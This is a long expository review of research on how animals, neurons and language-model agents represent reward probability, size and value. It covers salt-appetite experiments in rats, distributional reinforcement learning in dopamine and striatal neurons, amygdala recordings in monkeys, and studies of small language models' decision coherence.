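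Two explanations fit the results. People might plan with a full model but learn rewards faster than transitions. Or they might store the visits they would expect if they moved at random, so that no room has an entry near zero. Musial and colleagues prefer the second explanation, combined with some model-free learning, partly because it fitted the choices better. People also responded faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576), which is hard to explain if they were planning laboriously. However, the researchers devised the second explanation only after seeing the results, whereas the first was a known alternative that they had set out to rule out. Momennejad and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in response times. Both studies make a purely model-free account unlikely, since people could revalue a distant outcome without retracing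 the path to it, but there is weaker evidence that people do this by storing expected visits.

(The full study had 520 participants, half of them high-risk drinkers. The two groups used similar strategies, but both relied more on model-free learning when the task took place in a virtual bar.)

### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

In these experiments, people saw the new reward before they had to use it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, instead studied a revaluation the learner had never experienced.

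Researchers put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. One lever always preceded a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, delivered into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats gaped in disgust at the taste. Another lever preceded a squirt of sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. Approaching or avoiding a lever had no effect on what the rats received.

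After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these animals had never been short of it. The next day the levers appeared without the squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever did not change, so the drugs had not made levers attractive in general.

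The rats tasted the very salty water again only afterwards. They showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before, such as licking their paws, but the taste did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its appeal, although the rats had not tasted the water since the test.

A single stored value cannot explain this, because the rats had only disgusting experiences from which to learn the lever's value. The lever still predicted salt, but the weight on saltiness went from negative to positive. The rats had not learned the new weight by tasting salt while they needed sodium, so some mechanism in them must have linked that need to the learned prediction of a salty taste.

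The result also appears in neural activity. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which neurons in the ventral pallidum, a reward-related brain region, barely responded to a salt cue during training. Once the rats needed salt, these neurons fired at least as strongly for the salt cue as for a sugar cue, from the first presentation in that state.

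### How bodily needs could set the weights

Multiplying a cue's learned value by the strength of the current need works for food and hunger but not for very salty water, because its learned value is negative and multiplying it by a positive need leaves it negative. Multiplying by a negative number would make the value positive, but would also reverse the order of preference, so that a rat short of salt would prefer the saltiest water. Such rats still prefer moderately salty water. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) therefore used multiplication for pleasant outcomes but addition for unpleasant ones.

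Smith and Read avoid the switch by giving each outcome several attributes, each with its own need. In their example, moderately salty water supplies 0.5 units of sodium and does no harm. Strongly salty water supplies 1 unit but has a harm of −1, because too much salt is dangerous. The need to avoid harm stays at 2. The value of each drink is

need for sodium × sodium supplied + 2 × harm

| Need for sodium | Value of moderately salty water | Value of strongly salty water |
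|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

When the need is great enough, the strong solution becomes attractive but remains the worse of the two. Smith and Read chose these numbers to show that a single rule can produce the pattern, and did not estimate them from the rats' data. Their model assumes that the cue reactivates a stored representation of the taste, which the brain then re-evaluates in its current state. They call this "simulated retasting".

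The salt experiment therefore supports a stronger separation than the successor representation requires. If the rats had stored only one number for the value of each outcome, they would still have treated the salty water as disgusting. They must have kept some record of what the outcome was like, so that they could value its saltiness when their needs changed.

### Desire and predicted value

Robinson and Berridge call the pull of a cue *incentive salience*, or "wanting", which they distinguish from "liking", the pleasure of the outcome. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict. Toates added in the 1980s that this power depends on the body's current state, much as food tastes better to someone who is hungry.

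In a 2023 article, *Separating Desire from Prediction of Outcome Value*, Berridge argued that people and animals usually want what they expect to like, but that wanting can diverge from predicted value. The salt experiment looks like a clear case, because everything the rats remembered about the taste was bad.

How to interpret the rats' desire for salt depends on what "predicted value" means. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggested that the brain recomputes a cue's value from the identity of the expected outcome and the current state of the body. On that account, the rats' desire matched what salt was worth to them at the time, not the stored value of past tastes. Their facial movements support this reading. Near the end of the salt lever's appearance, before they had tasted the salt again, over 80% of the rats made movements associated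 with pleasant tastes, which suggests that they expected something good.

Dayan and Berridge admit that this takes more than ordinary planning. A planner can predict the salty taste, but the only value in memory for that taste is disgust, so something else has to supply a value that the animal has never experienced.

Drug effects are better evidence for a real split between desire and predicted value. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* also considers amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, and the lasting changes that repeated drug use leaves in that system. Both can make a cue for sugar more attractive. Neither creates a need for sugar, so recomputing the sugar's value from bodily need does not explain the effect. Defending the link between desire and predicted value would require showing that the drug also raises the value the animal expects from the sugar.

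The role of dopamine in salt appetite is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the responses of dopamine neurons to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of those neurons, left salt appetite unchanged. That result concerns the appetite for salt, not attraction to a learned cue, so it does not rule out a role for dopamine in Robinson and Berridge's experiment.

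In a 2020 essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that evolution could build in a desire for salt when sodium is low, but not the knowledge that a particular lever means salt. He suggested that an inborn part of the brain learns to detect, from activity in the parts that model the world, when a salty taste is coming, using the real taste as its training signal. Inborn circuits can then reward the expectation of salt when the body needs it. He drew an analogy to machine learning, where designers could train detectors on an AI system's internal activity and calculate its reward from what it expects to happen, using a rule they can change later.

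The rats' behaviour fits this proposal, but it would also fit other ways of linking need to a predicted taste. The analogy is also limited in practice, because a rat's tongue reliably detects salt, while designers have no comparable sensor for most of what they would want an AI system to value.

### Language models that state a probability before they see the payoffs

A language model can state an outcome's probability in words, so researchers can ask for it before mentioning the stakes instead of inferring it from the model's choices. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether small models keep a probability fixed when only the payoffs change, and whether they then act on it.

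Each case has two possible actions, to act or to hold, and acting is right if some event is true. Acting when the event is false costs c_FP, the cost of a false positive. Holding when it is true costs c_FN, the cost of a false negative. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and holding has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The two are equal at

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

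The model should act if the predicted probability is at least a threshold, p*, and hold otherwise. For example, a college may use the model to decide whether to support a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support carries a loss of 100 and a missed dropout a loss of 1,000, p* is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. The college should then offer support whenever the predicted probability of dropout is at least p*, even if the student will probably stay.

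Yamin and colleagues wrote 200 such cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. They asked each model five times for a probability from the evidence alone and averaged the answers. They also gave the model the same evidence with the costs in a fresh conversation, and asked for a probability and a decision. They combined each case with five pairs of costs and eight descriptions of the decision, including insurance, betting and abstract ratios.

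This design measures two mistakes separately. *Belief distortion* is the average difference between the original probability and the one the model outputs with its decision. *Decision error* is the share of decisions that contradict the threshold rule, given the probability in the same answer. Suppose a model first estimates a 0.30 chance that the student will drop out. If it later outputs 0.05 and holds, its belief distortion is 0.25, but its decision is consistent with the new probability. If it holds with the estimate still at 0.30, it has made a decision error without any belief distortion.

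Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, some difference would appear even without distortion. The researchers measured this noise by repeating prompts and removed it with

excess distortion = √(measured distortion² − noise²)

A measured distortion of 0.20 with noise of 0.12, for example, leaves an excess of 0.16.

The tests covered six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, and larger models did little better. Excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24, so mentioning the costs was enough to change the stated probabilities substantially. Writing out the reasoning first reduced decision error to 5–8% for three of the models, but did not reliably make the stated probabilities more stable.

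The researchers then trained each model on examples that combined its own original probability with the decision that probability implies. The aim was to make the models consistent, not to make their probabilities more accurate. After training on direct answers, excess distortion fell to 0.02–0.12. Decision error also fell for every model, but remained at 16–43% for kinds of payoff absent from training. After training on written reasoning, the three models above made the wrong decision less than 2% of the time when the description was familiar.

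The two skills also generalized differently in the models trained on direct answers. Unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs made decisions worse but raised belief distortion by at most 0.02. Unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled distortion but hardly affected decisions. This is good evidence that holding a probability steady and applying payoffs to it are partly separate abilities in these models, though it doesn't show that the models store them in different places. The models were also small and faced two-way choices, and earlier work found frontier models fairly but not perfectly coherent.

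The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half the cases. A model can still estimate a probability in those cases, but it can't decide what to do without the missing costs. Before training, the models identified what was missing in only 11–43% of cases when they answered directly. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases. But models trained to spot missing costs misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the complete cases. Using a separately trained model for the complete cases gave the best overall results for five of the six.

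### Leaving the decision to a solver

Another approach takes only the probabilities from a language model and leaves the choice to a standard algorithm. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) apply it to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. They list the states a task can be in, estimate the probability of each move's outcomes, assign a cost to each move, and compute the policy with the lowest expected total cost. A program then makes the moves the policy covers and calls the language model for everything else. They call the combination a *Bellman language model*, after Richard Bellman's equation for the best move in each state.

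They compared the two ways of deciding in a simulated coding task with 46 states, where each move takes some number of minutes. They had the true probabilities, so they could calculate any policy's expected time exactly.

| Who chose the moves | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Solver with a language model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
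| Language model, quick judgment | 32.96 |

The model's probability estimates were accurate enough that using them did not worsen performance, but its own choices took 8 to 10% longer. Those choices matched the best policy in only 54% of states when it judged quickly and 59% when it reasoned first. So the model estimated the probabilities well here but was weak at combining them with outcome values over several steps.

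Some features of the experiment's setup favour this conclusion. Claude, the language model that made the estimates, had also written the simulated task and its probabilities, which may have made the probabilities easier to guess. The choices made after reasoning came from an older version, Claude Opus 5, so the experiment may overstate the gap for those choices. Vatsa and Eiers also supplied a good list of states, and producing one is often the hard part.

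Rough estimates can be enough because an error matters only if it changes the decision. Vatsa and Eiers give the example of a failed software test, which may mean that a recent change broke something or may be a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours, undoing a harmless change wastes one hour, and asking a person to look takes 15 minutes. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure wastes 2b hours on average and undoing the change wastes 1 − b hours. Ignoring is therefore best when b is below 0.125, undoing is best when b is above 0.75, and asking is best in between. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate of 0.3 still leads to the right action, which is to ask. If it is 0.7, an estimate of 0.8 leads to undoing the change when asking would be better.

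The same probabilities can call for different decisions when the time each action takes changes. In a simplified telephone-support example, a customer can't send picture messages, and the agent must decide what to check first. Roaming is a fault in 75% of past cases, airplane mode in 50% and the network setting in 50%, and a case can have several faults. Checking roaming or airplane mode takes one exchange each with the customer, and checking the network setting takes two. Ranking the checks by probability per exchange puts the network setting last. If all three took the same number of exchanges, the network setting would tie with airplane mode.

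The approach helped an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, far more on a full benchmark of telephone support than on the coding task. The model solved 33 of 114 cases on its own and 109 with the final controller. Weighing probabilities and costs explains little of that gain. In a test with an earlier controller, the model solved 102 cases when the order of checks was calculated from probabilities and costs, 97 when the order was random, and 31 without the controller. On its own, the model had mostly failed by passing customers to a human while there were still checks to try, and the controller made it finish them.

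## Learning the whole distribution of rewards

Dayan's successor representation can learn how often food arrives only if the agent already recognizes "food" and "nothing" as different states. *Distributional reinforcement learning* needs no list of outcomes. Like Rescorla and Wagner's rule, it uses only the amounts of reward, but it learns how they vary as well as their average.

### Many predictors, one reward

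The learner keeps many predictions for each situation. They all learn from the same rewards, but each has its own two learning rates, a⁺ for positive errors and a⁻ for negative ones. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, give the rule for a single predictor:

V ← V + a⁺(R − V) if R is larger than V

V ← V + a⁻(R − V) otherwise

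Suppose a reward of size m arrives with probability p, and otherwise nothing does. V lies between 0 and m, so every reward produces a positive error and every omission a negative one. The upward and downward steps cancel on average when

p · a⁺(m − V) = (1 − p) · a⁻V

and solving for V gives

V = m·a⁺p / (a⁺p + a⁻(1 − p))

With equal learning rates, V settles at pm, the ordinary expected value. Predictors with a larger a⁺ settle above the expected value and are called optimistic, while those with a larger a⁻ settle below it and are called pessimistic. If the reward is certain (p = 1), V settles at m regardless of the learning rates.

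Let b = a⁺/(a⁺ + a⁻), which is close to 0 for a very pessimistic predictor and close to 1 for a very optimistic one. The table shows the values that five predictors converge to for three options, each with an expected value of 0.5.

| b | Size 0.5, certain | Size 1, probability 0.5 | Size 2, probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
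| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A single-number learner has only the middle row. The values in the other rows are equal for the sure reward and spread out for the gambles, more widely for the riskier one. Statisticians call these resting points *expectiles*. The mean is the expectile with b = 0.5, much as the median is the middle quantile.

When rewards are spread over time, the learner replaces R with the reward just received plus a discounted sample from its predictions for the next state. The predictors then describe the distribution of total future reward.

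### Recovering size and probability

If an option pays either one fixed amount or nothing, two predictors are enough to recover both the size and the probability. Turning the formula upside down gives

1/V = 1/m + (1/m) · ((1 − p)/p) · (a⁻/a⁺)

For the gamble of size 1 at probability 0.5, a predictor with equal rates settles at 0.5, and one with a⁺ three times a⁻ settles at 0.75. Putting both values into the equation gives m = 1 and p = 0.5. If told that the reward will now be 2 units, this learner could work out a new expected value of 1, which a single-number learner could not do.

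The calculation fails if the reward varies in size. If an option always gives a reward, but the reward is 0.5 or 1.5 equally often, the same two predictors settle at 1 and 1.25. The equation then gives a size of 1.43 and a probability of 0.7, both wrong. A third predictor, with a⁻ three times a⁺, can reveal the mistake. It settles at 0.75, but a reward of 1.43 with probability 0.7 would make it settle at about 0.63. A learner that stored only a mean and a variance could not make this check.

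### Quantiles and histograms

Other versions store different descriptions of the same distribution. In the *quantile* version, each predictor uses only the sign of the error. It moves up by a⁺ if the reward is larger than predicted and down by a⁻ if it is smaller, and settles where a fraction b of rewards fall below it. For a reward of size 1 that arrives 80% of the time, predictors with b below 0.2 settle at 0 and the rest at 1. If the values of b are evenly spaced, the fraction of predictors at 0 is the probability of no reward.

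The *categorical* version stores a histogram. The designer lists possible amounts in advance, and the learner stores a probability for each. For the gamble, it stores a probability of 0.5 for each of the amounts 0 and 1. For the sure reward of 0.5, it stores a probability of 1 for that amount. This version comes closest to separating size from probability, because the sizes are fixed and the learner adjusts only the probabilities. But the listed amounts have to be close enough together. If the list contained only 0 and 1, and the learner divided a reward of 0.5 evenly between them, the sure reward and the gamble would have identical histograms.

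In the *Laplace code*, each unit has a threshold and learns the probability that the reward will exceed it. A unit with a threshold just above zero therefore learns the probability of getting any reward.

Machine learning researchers adopted these methods because they improve performance on tasks such as Atari video games, even when only the average reward matters. Lowet and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better internal representations of the agent's situation. Learning the distribution also helps when more than the average matters. For example, an animal that needs at least 1 unit of food to survive the night should prefer a 50% chance of 1 unit to a certain 0.5 units, although the averages are equal.

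### What the distribution leaves out

The distribution of total reward does not record which outcome produced each amount. Suppose a button delivers an apple half the time and a pear the other half, and each is worth 1 to the agent. Every predictor settles at 1. If apples then become worthless, the button's reward should be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the stored distribution does not show that half of the rewards came from apples. The agent has to learn the button's distribution again, whereas an agent with a successor representation would only have to change the stored value of an apple.

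For the same reason, the probability of "nothing" can be read from the distribution only in simple cases. A total of 0 might mean that nothing happened, that a worthless outcome occurred, or that a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancelled out. Variable delay adds another ambiguity because it spreads out the predictors even when the reward is guaranteed and its size is fixed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 has a discounted total of 1 if it comes at once and about 0.48 if it comes seven steps later.

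The spread can also be misleading while the agent is still learning. Suppose a sure reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Every predictor eventually reaches 0.5, so the problem is temporary, unlike in Morén and Balkenius's two-unit model, which can't distinguish a halved reward from a gamble even in the long run. But if a⁺ and a⁻ add up to 0.2, then after ten trials the predictor with b = 0.1 is at 0.57 and the one with b = 0.9 is still at 0.91, so the new reward looks variable even though it is certain.

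In extinction, all the predictions eventually fall to zero. Learning the whole distribution therefore does not by itself explain savings, which is the faster relearning that occurs when rewards return.

### Reversal points in dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire above their baseline rate when a reward is larger than predicted and below it when a reward is smaller. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues used existing recordings from mice to test whether these neurons all share one prediction. They looked at each neuron's *reversal point*, the reward size at which its response switches from below baseline to above it. A reward of that size matches the prediction underlying the neuron's response, so the reversal point shows what that prediction is.

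The neurons had different reversal points, whereas they would have had the same one if they all shared one prediction. Among 16 neurons from one mouse, a 5-microlitre reward raised the firing of some significantly above baseline and lowered that of others significantly below it.

Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, lists three further findings from the study. The neurons differed in how strongly they weighted positive errors relative to negative ones. Those that gave more weight to positive errors tended to have higher reversal points. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' reversal points and weights. The link between weights and reversal points is the most specific evidence for the theory, because it follows directly from the formula for V and random differences between neurons would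 not produce it.

Dabney and colleagues also used cues that signalled a reward with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. By the formula, for a reward of size 1, a predictor with b = 0.9 settles at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 for the three cues, so its value for the 50% cue is close to its value for the 90% cue. A predictor with b = 0.1 settles at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so its value for the 50% cue is closer to its value for the 10% cue. The researchers found both patterns among the neurons.

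They checked several less interesting explanations:

- **Noise.** If all neurons had the same prediction and differed only by chance, a neuron's reversal point in one half of the trials would not predict its reversal point in the other half. Simulations confirmed this, and the real neurons did not fit the pattern.
- **A fixed bias in each neuron.** Simulated neurons with such a bias had consistent reversal points, but the relationship between reversal points and weights ran in the opposite direction from the real one.
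- **The wrong response curve.** Fitting straight lines to curved responses can create a false correlation between weights and reversal points. The correlation remained when the researchers fitted curves instead.
- **The animal's motivation.** Differences in licking between sessions did not explain which neurons were optimistic, and neurons recorded at the same time also differed.

These checks make it likely that the differences between neurons are real and systematic, but they do not establish that the brain uses those differences to learn a distribution.

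### Other reasons for the spread

A population of neurons might have different reversal points simply because that is an efficient way to signal rewards. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so a population can convey more information if its members are sensitive to different parts of the range of likely rewards. Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, worked out the best arrangement mathematically and compared it with dopamine neurons in mice and macaques. In both, the midpoints of the response curves covered the range of rewards, and the curves were steeper when that range was narrower. An earlier conference version reports that the same principle explains why a neuron's asymmetry is related to its threshold.

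This account explains much of the same evidence without a family of separate predictors. The neurons still carry information about the distribution, because the best arrangement depends on which rewards are likely. The two accounts differ on whether other parts of the brain use these signals to learn many predictions or just one. Louie's proposal is easier to reconcile with distributional learning. The distributional theory assumes that errors are weighted unequally, and Louie's proposal derives this weighting from normalization, a way of coding rewards in relative terms.

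Some of the spread in dopamine neurons' responses may have little to do with reward. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) recorded 52 dopamine neurons in 30 mice that had learned that the start of a tone predicted a reward two seconds later. The activity of 16 neurons was related to the reward, 17 to licking and 8 to other movements, with some neurons in more than one group. The activity of another 20 was not clearly related to anything the researchers measured. Responses also varied with where in the brain a neuron probably sent its signals.

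Licking and movement could therefore make neurons look more optimistic or pessimistic than they are. But the tone always predicted the same reward, so this experiment could not measure reversal points or test whether they depend on the reward distribution. Avvisati and colleagues favour a version of the distributional theory in which the spread differs between target regions. In their simulations, the groups of neurons that probably project to two of the four regions studied learned more accurate values than a single mixed population, while the other two groups consistently underestimated rewards.

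A neuron might also seem optimistic because it responds to the particular picture used as a cue. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* tested this in the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, using two pictures for each level of reward. Neurons' reversal points with one set of pictures were correlated with their reversal points with the other (R = 0.41). Picture preference therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

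### Optimistic and pessimistic cells in the striatum

If the brain learns a distribution, the most likely place for it to store the predictions is the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is the main target of dopamine neurons. Lowet and colleagues looked for these predictions there in a 2025 *Nature* study.

The researchers trained thirsty mice to associate odours with water. Two odours meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres every time, and two meant either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal probability. The fixed and variable odours had the same average reward, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both. Because each distribution had two odours, the researchers could separate responses to the distribution from responses to a particular smell.

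The recordings covered 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. In the last second before the water arrived, the pattern of activity differed more between a fixed and a variable odour than between two odours with the same distribution. A program trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour could also tell the other fixed odour from the other variable odour at better than chance. The information was spread across the population, and fewer individual neurons tracked variance than expected from the neurons' responses to specific odours.

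To see whether dopamine was necessary, the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine inputs to one side of the striatum in five mice before training. The damaged side still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours, but it distinguished fixed from variable odours less well than the intact side. This is difficult to explain if differences among dopamine neurons serve only to signal rewards efficiently, because the spread of rewards then need not affect what the striatum learns. It is harder to interpret the damaged side's continued ability to learn average rewards, because some dopamine neurons remained and information could have arrived from the intact side through the cortex. Lowet and colleagues also raise the more radical possibility that learning the average doesn't require dopamine.

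They proposed that the two main types of neuron in the striatum, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors, have different roles. D1 cells strengthen their connections mostly after positive errors, which would make them optimistic. D2 cells do so mostly after negative errors, which would make them pessimistic, and they become less active as the predicted reward rises.

In this model, an optimistic predictor (b = 0.9) settles at 5.6 microlitres for the variable odours, and a pessimistic one (b = 0.1) settles at 2.4. Both settle at 4 for the fixed odours and at 0 for the unrewarded ones. The model therefore predicts that activity in optimistic cells will differ more between variable and unrewarded odours than between fixed and unrewarded odours, and that the reverse will hold in pessimistic cells. The researchers imaged 945 D1 cells and 1,106 D2 cells, in four mice each, and found this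 reversal.

A simpler model by John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz also learns about variability from D1 and D2 cells, but with only two numbers, one for each cell type. The D1 number grows with positive errors, the D2 number grows with negative errors, and both slowly decay. Their difference estimates the average reward, and their sum estimates its spread. With the settings that Lowet and colleagues used, the difference settles at about 0.45 for both the gamble of size 1 and the sure reward of 0.5. The decay makes this estimate slightly too low. The sum is 5 for the gamble and 0.45 for the sure reward.

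To compare the models, Lowet and colleagues used light to switch D1 or D2 cells on or off while mice waited for water, and measured the change in licking. The variable odour now predicted either 0 or 8 microlitres of water. Their model of many optimistic and pessimistic predictors matched the changes best, along with a nearly identical quantile version.

The study is strong evidence that the striatum holds information about the spread of rewards and that this depends on dopamine. It is weaker evidence that the striatum stores reward probability separately from size, because in the main recordings every rewarded odour always brought some water, so the chance of getting nothing was the same for all of them. The researchers could also decode complete reward distributions from the neurons, even for odours left out of the decoder's training. But there were only three distributions to choose from,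 so this does not show that the neurons could represent an unfamiliar one.

### Adding time to the map

Predictors with different discount factors can together distinguish a large late reward from a small early one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of size 1 seven steps away has the same value as an immediate reward of about 0.48, but with γ = 0.8 its value is only about 0.21.

Different discount factors do not separate reward size from probability, however; that also requires optimistic and pessimistic predictors. A learner whose predictors vary in both discount factor and optimism could, in principle, learn how likely each reward size is at each delay.

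In *Dopamine neurons encode a multidimensional probabilistic map of future reward*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues looked for this combination in mice that had learned to associate cues with rewards. Dopamine neurons differed in how steeply their responses fell with delay and in how sensitive they were to reward size. The researchers used 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of likely reward sizes and times. The predicted times correlated with when the mice began to act in anticipation, which suggests that the animals used similar information.

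The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (*Nature*, 2025) lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one mouse. No recording session had more than six of these neurons. The map therefore combines neurons from different mice and days, and the study does not establish that any one mouse's brain assembles such a map.

The supplement also reports a test of whether the neurons adapt to the delays an animal encounters. If long delays disappear, neurons should shift towards distinguishing short ones, which means lower discount factors. The discount factors did fall when the researchers removed the longest delay (one-tailed p = 0.04), but the expected rise after removing the shortest was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Such adaptation would suggest that the differences between neurons serve to represent reward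 times, but the evidence for it is modest.

Five neurons had estimated discount factors above 1, which would mean they responded more strongly to later rewards. Three of the five came from recordings without the zero-delay cue, which made their discount factors harder to estimate. When the researchers substituted an approximate value for the missing response, the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1.

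Sousa and colleagues also simulated foraging animals and found that a joint map of reward size and time helped when the available rewards or the animal's needs changed. For example, a hungry animal with little time left could give more weight to large, early rewards without relearning the map.

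## How neurons and language models encode probability, size and prediction error

The dopamine recordings described above show that a population of neurons can carry information about a whole distribution of rewards, but not whether any single neuron responds to the probability of a reward regardless of its size. Researchers can test this directly by signaling probability and size separately. For example, a monkey might see a picture that means "75% chance" and, about a second later, a bar that means "a large amount of juice". A neuron that responds only to the picture carries information about probability, while one that responds only to the bar carries information about size.

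### Separate cues for probability and size

In *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes*, Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza (2025) used this design with two monkeys and recorded 483 amygdala neurons. The cues combined three probabilities (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) with five reward sizes, and the monkeys made no choices. Two kinds of picture, a coloured pattern and a black-and-white disc, represented each probability, so the researchers could separate a response to probability from a response to a particular image.

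Of the 483 neurons, 148 (about 30%) gave a graded response to probability. Of these, 84 did so with both kinds of picture, but 14 of the 84 fired more for high probabilities with one kind and less with the other, leaving 70 with a consistent signal. The researchers sampled about 1,000 neurons and mostly kept those that seemed to react to something in the task, so the percentages would be lower for the amygdala as a whole.

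A second analysis pooled the two kinds of picture and compared each neuron's response to the probability cue with its response to the size cue. In this analysis, 19 neurons responded only to probability, 52 only to size and 69 to both. A third analysis used a time window that slid across the whole trial, and the corresponding counts were 50, 129 and 74. Some neurons do seem to respond to probability alone, but their number depends heavily on the method.

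The neurons that respond to both cues are harder to interpret. While the size is still unknown, expected value is proportional to probability, so a response to the first cue could reflect either. Once the second cue appears, a neuron that carries expected value should follow the product of probability and size. Only 30 neurons (6%) did so after the researchers controlled for probability, size and risk, which is no more than chance would produce. The researchers constructed expected value by multiplying the average response of the probability neurons by that of the size neurons, and the result matched the animals' choices in a separate test. Because they did the multiplication themselves, this shows only that the neurons carried the probability and size signals needed to compute expected value.

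Risk signals were easier to find than expected-value signals. The activity of 99 neurons followed the variance of the reward, which is m²p(1 − p) for a reward of size m and probability p. For a reward of size 1, the variance is 0.19 at probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, so a risk neuron should respond similarly to the two outer probabilities. The clearest cases were 33 neurons that responded differently to the middle probability at the first cue and then followed the full variance at the second. Variance also grows with reward size, so the two are easy to confuse. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data, the activity of 38 of the 99 neurons was still reliably related to risk and not to size.

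The probability signal was also brief. A program could decode probability from the whole population of neurons during the first cue and the pause after it, but once the size cue appeared, it could decode only size and risk. Unlike Morén and Balkenius's model, which maintains its two estimates side by side, the amygdala as a whole did not keep probability decodable alongside size, even though the risk signal depends on both.

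The population code also partly merged probability and size. A program trained to distinguish low from high probabilities could distinguish small from large rewards without further training. "Likely" and "large" must therefore produce similar patterns of activity, and the shared pattern alone could signal to another brain area that a cue was good, but not whether the reward was likely or large. The transfer worked in both directions in the lateral nucleus, where sensory information enters the amygdala, but in the basolateral nucleus a program trained on size could not decode probability.

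### Trading probability against size

If an animal will accept a smaller chance in exchange for a larger reward, some neurons should reflect its rate of exchange. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, looked for this rate in the amygdala. The axiom in the title belongs to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Suppose an animal prefers A to B and B to C. The axiom says that there is exactly one probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

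pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

where the left side is a gamble between A and C, and ~ means that the animal likes both sides equally. This rules out an A so good that any chance of it, however small, beats B.

If a gamble gives 0.6 ml of juice (A) with probability p and 0.05 ml (C) otherwise, an animal that cared only about the average amount would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 0.4 ml (B) at p = (0.4 − 0.05)/(0.6 − 0.05), or about 0.64. Both monkeys generally became indifferent at lower probabilities than the average amounts implied, so they liked risk.

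The researchers recorded another 156 amygdala neurons in a task without choices. They classified 27 as coding probability, 39 as coding size and 10 as coding both. They compared the probability neurons' responses to a gamble with the size neurons' responses to a sure amount. On average, the response to the gamble was lower when the animal preferred the sure amount, higher when it preferred the gamble, and not significantly different when it was indifferent. The match was worse when the researchers substituted a different sure amount or the other animal's. This suggests that separate groups of neurons express probability and size on a common scale that fits each animal's preferences. But the gamble always had the same size, and the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two responses are equal.

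The researchers also reanalysed 233 neurons from a task in which the same monkeys did choose between options. Each option was an image with a bar across it. The bar showed the size of the reward. The image's reward probability changed every 15 to 40 trials, so the monkeys had to learn it from experience. When the first option appeared, 24 neurons coded probability alone, 48 coded size alone and 28 coded both.

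For each of those 28, the researchers calculated a neural indifference point, the probability at which the neuron responded equally to a variable option and a fixed one. Any neuron that fires more for both likelier and larger rewards may have such a point, so finding one proves little. More informatively, in 16 of the 28 neurons the neural points rose and fell with the animal's own indifference points across different pairs of options. Over the whole group, the gap between the two averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neurons matched the animals well on average but only roughly in any single comparison.

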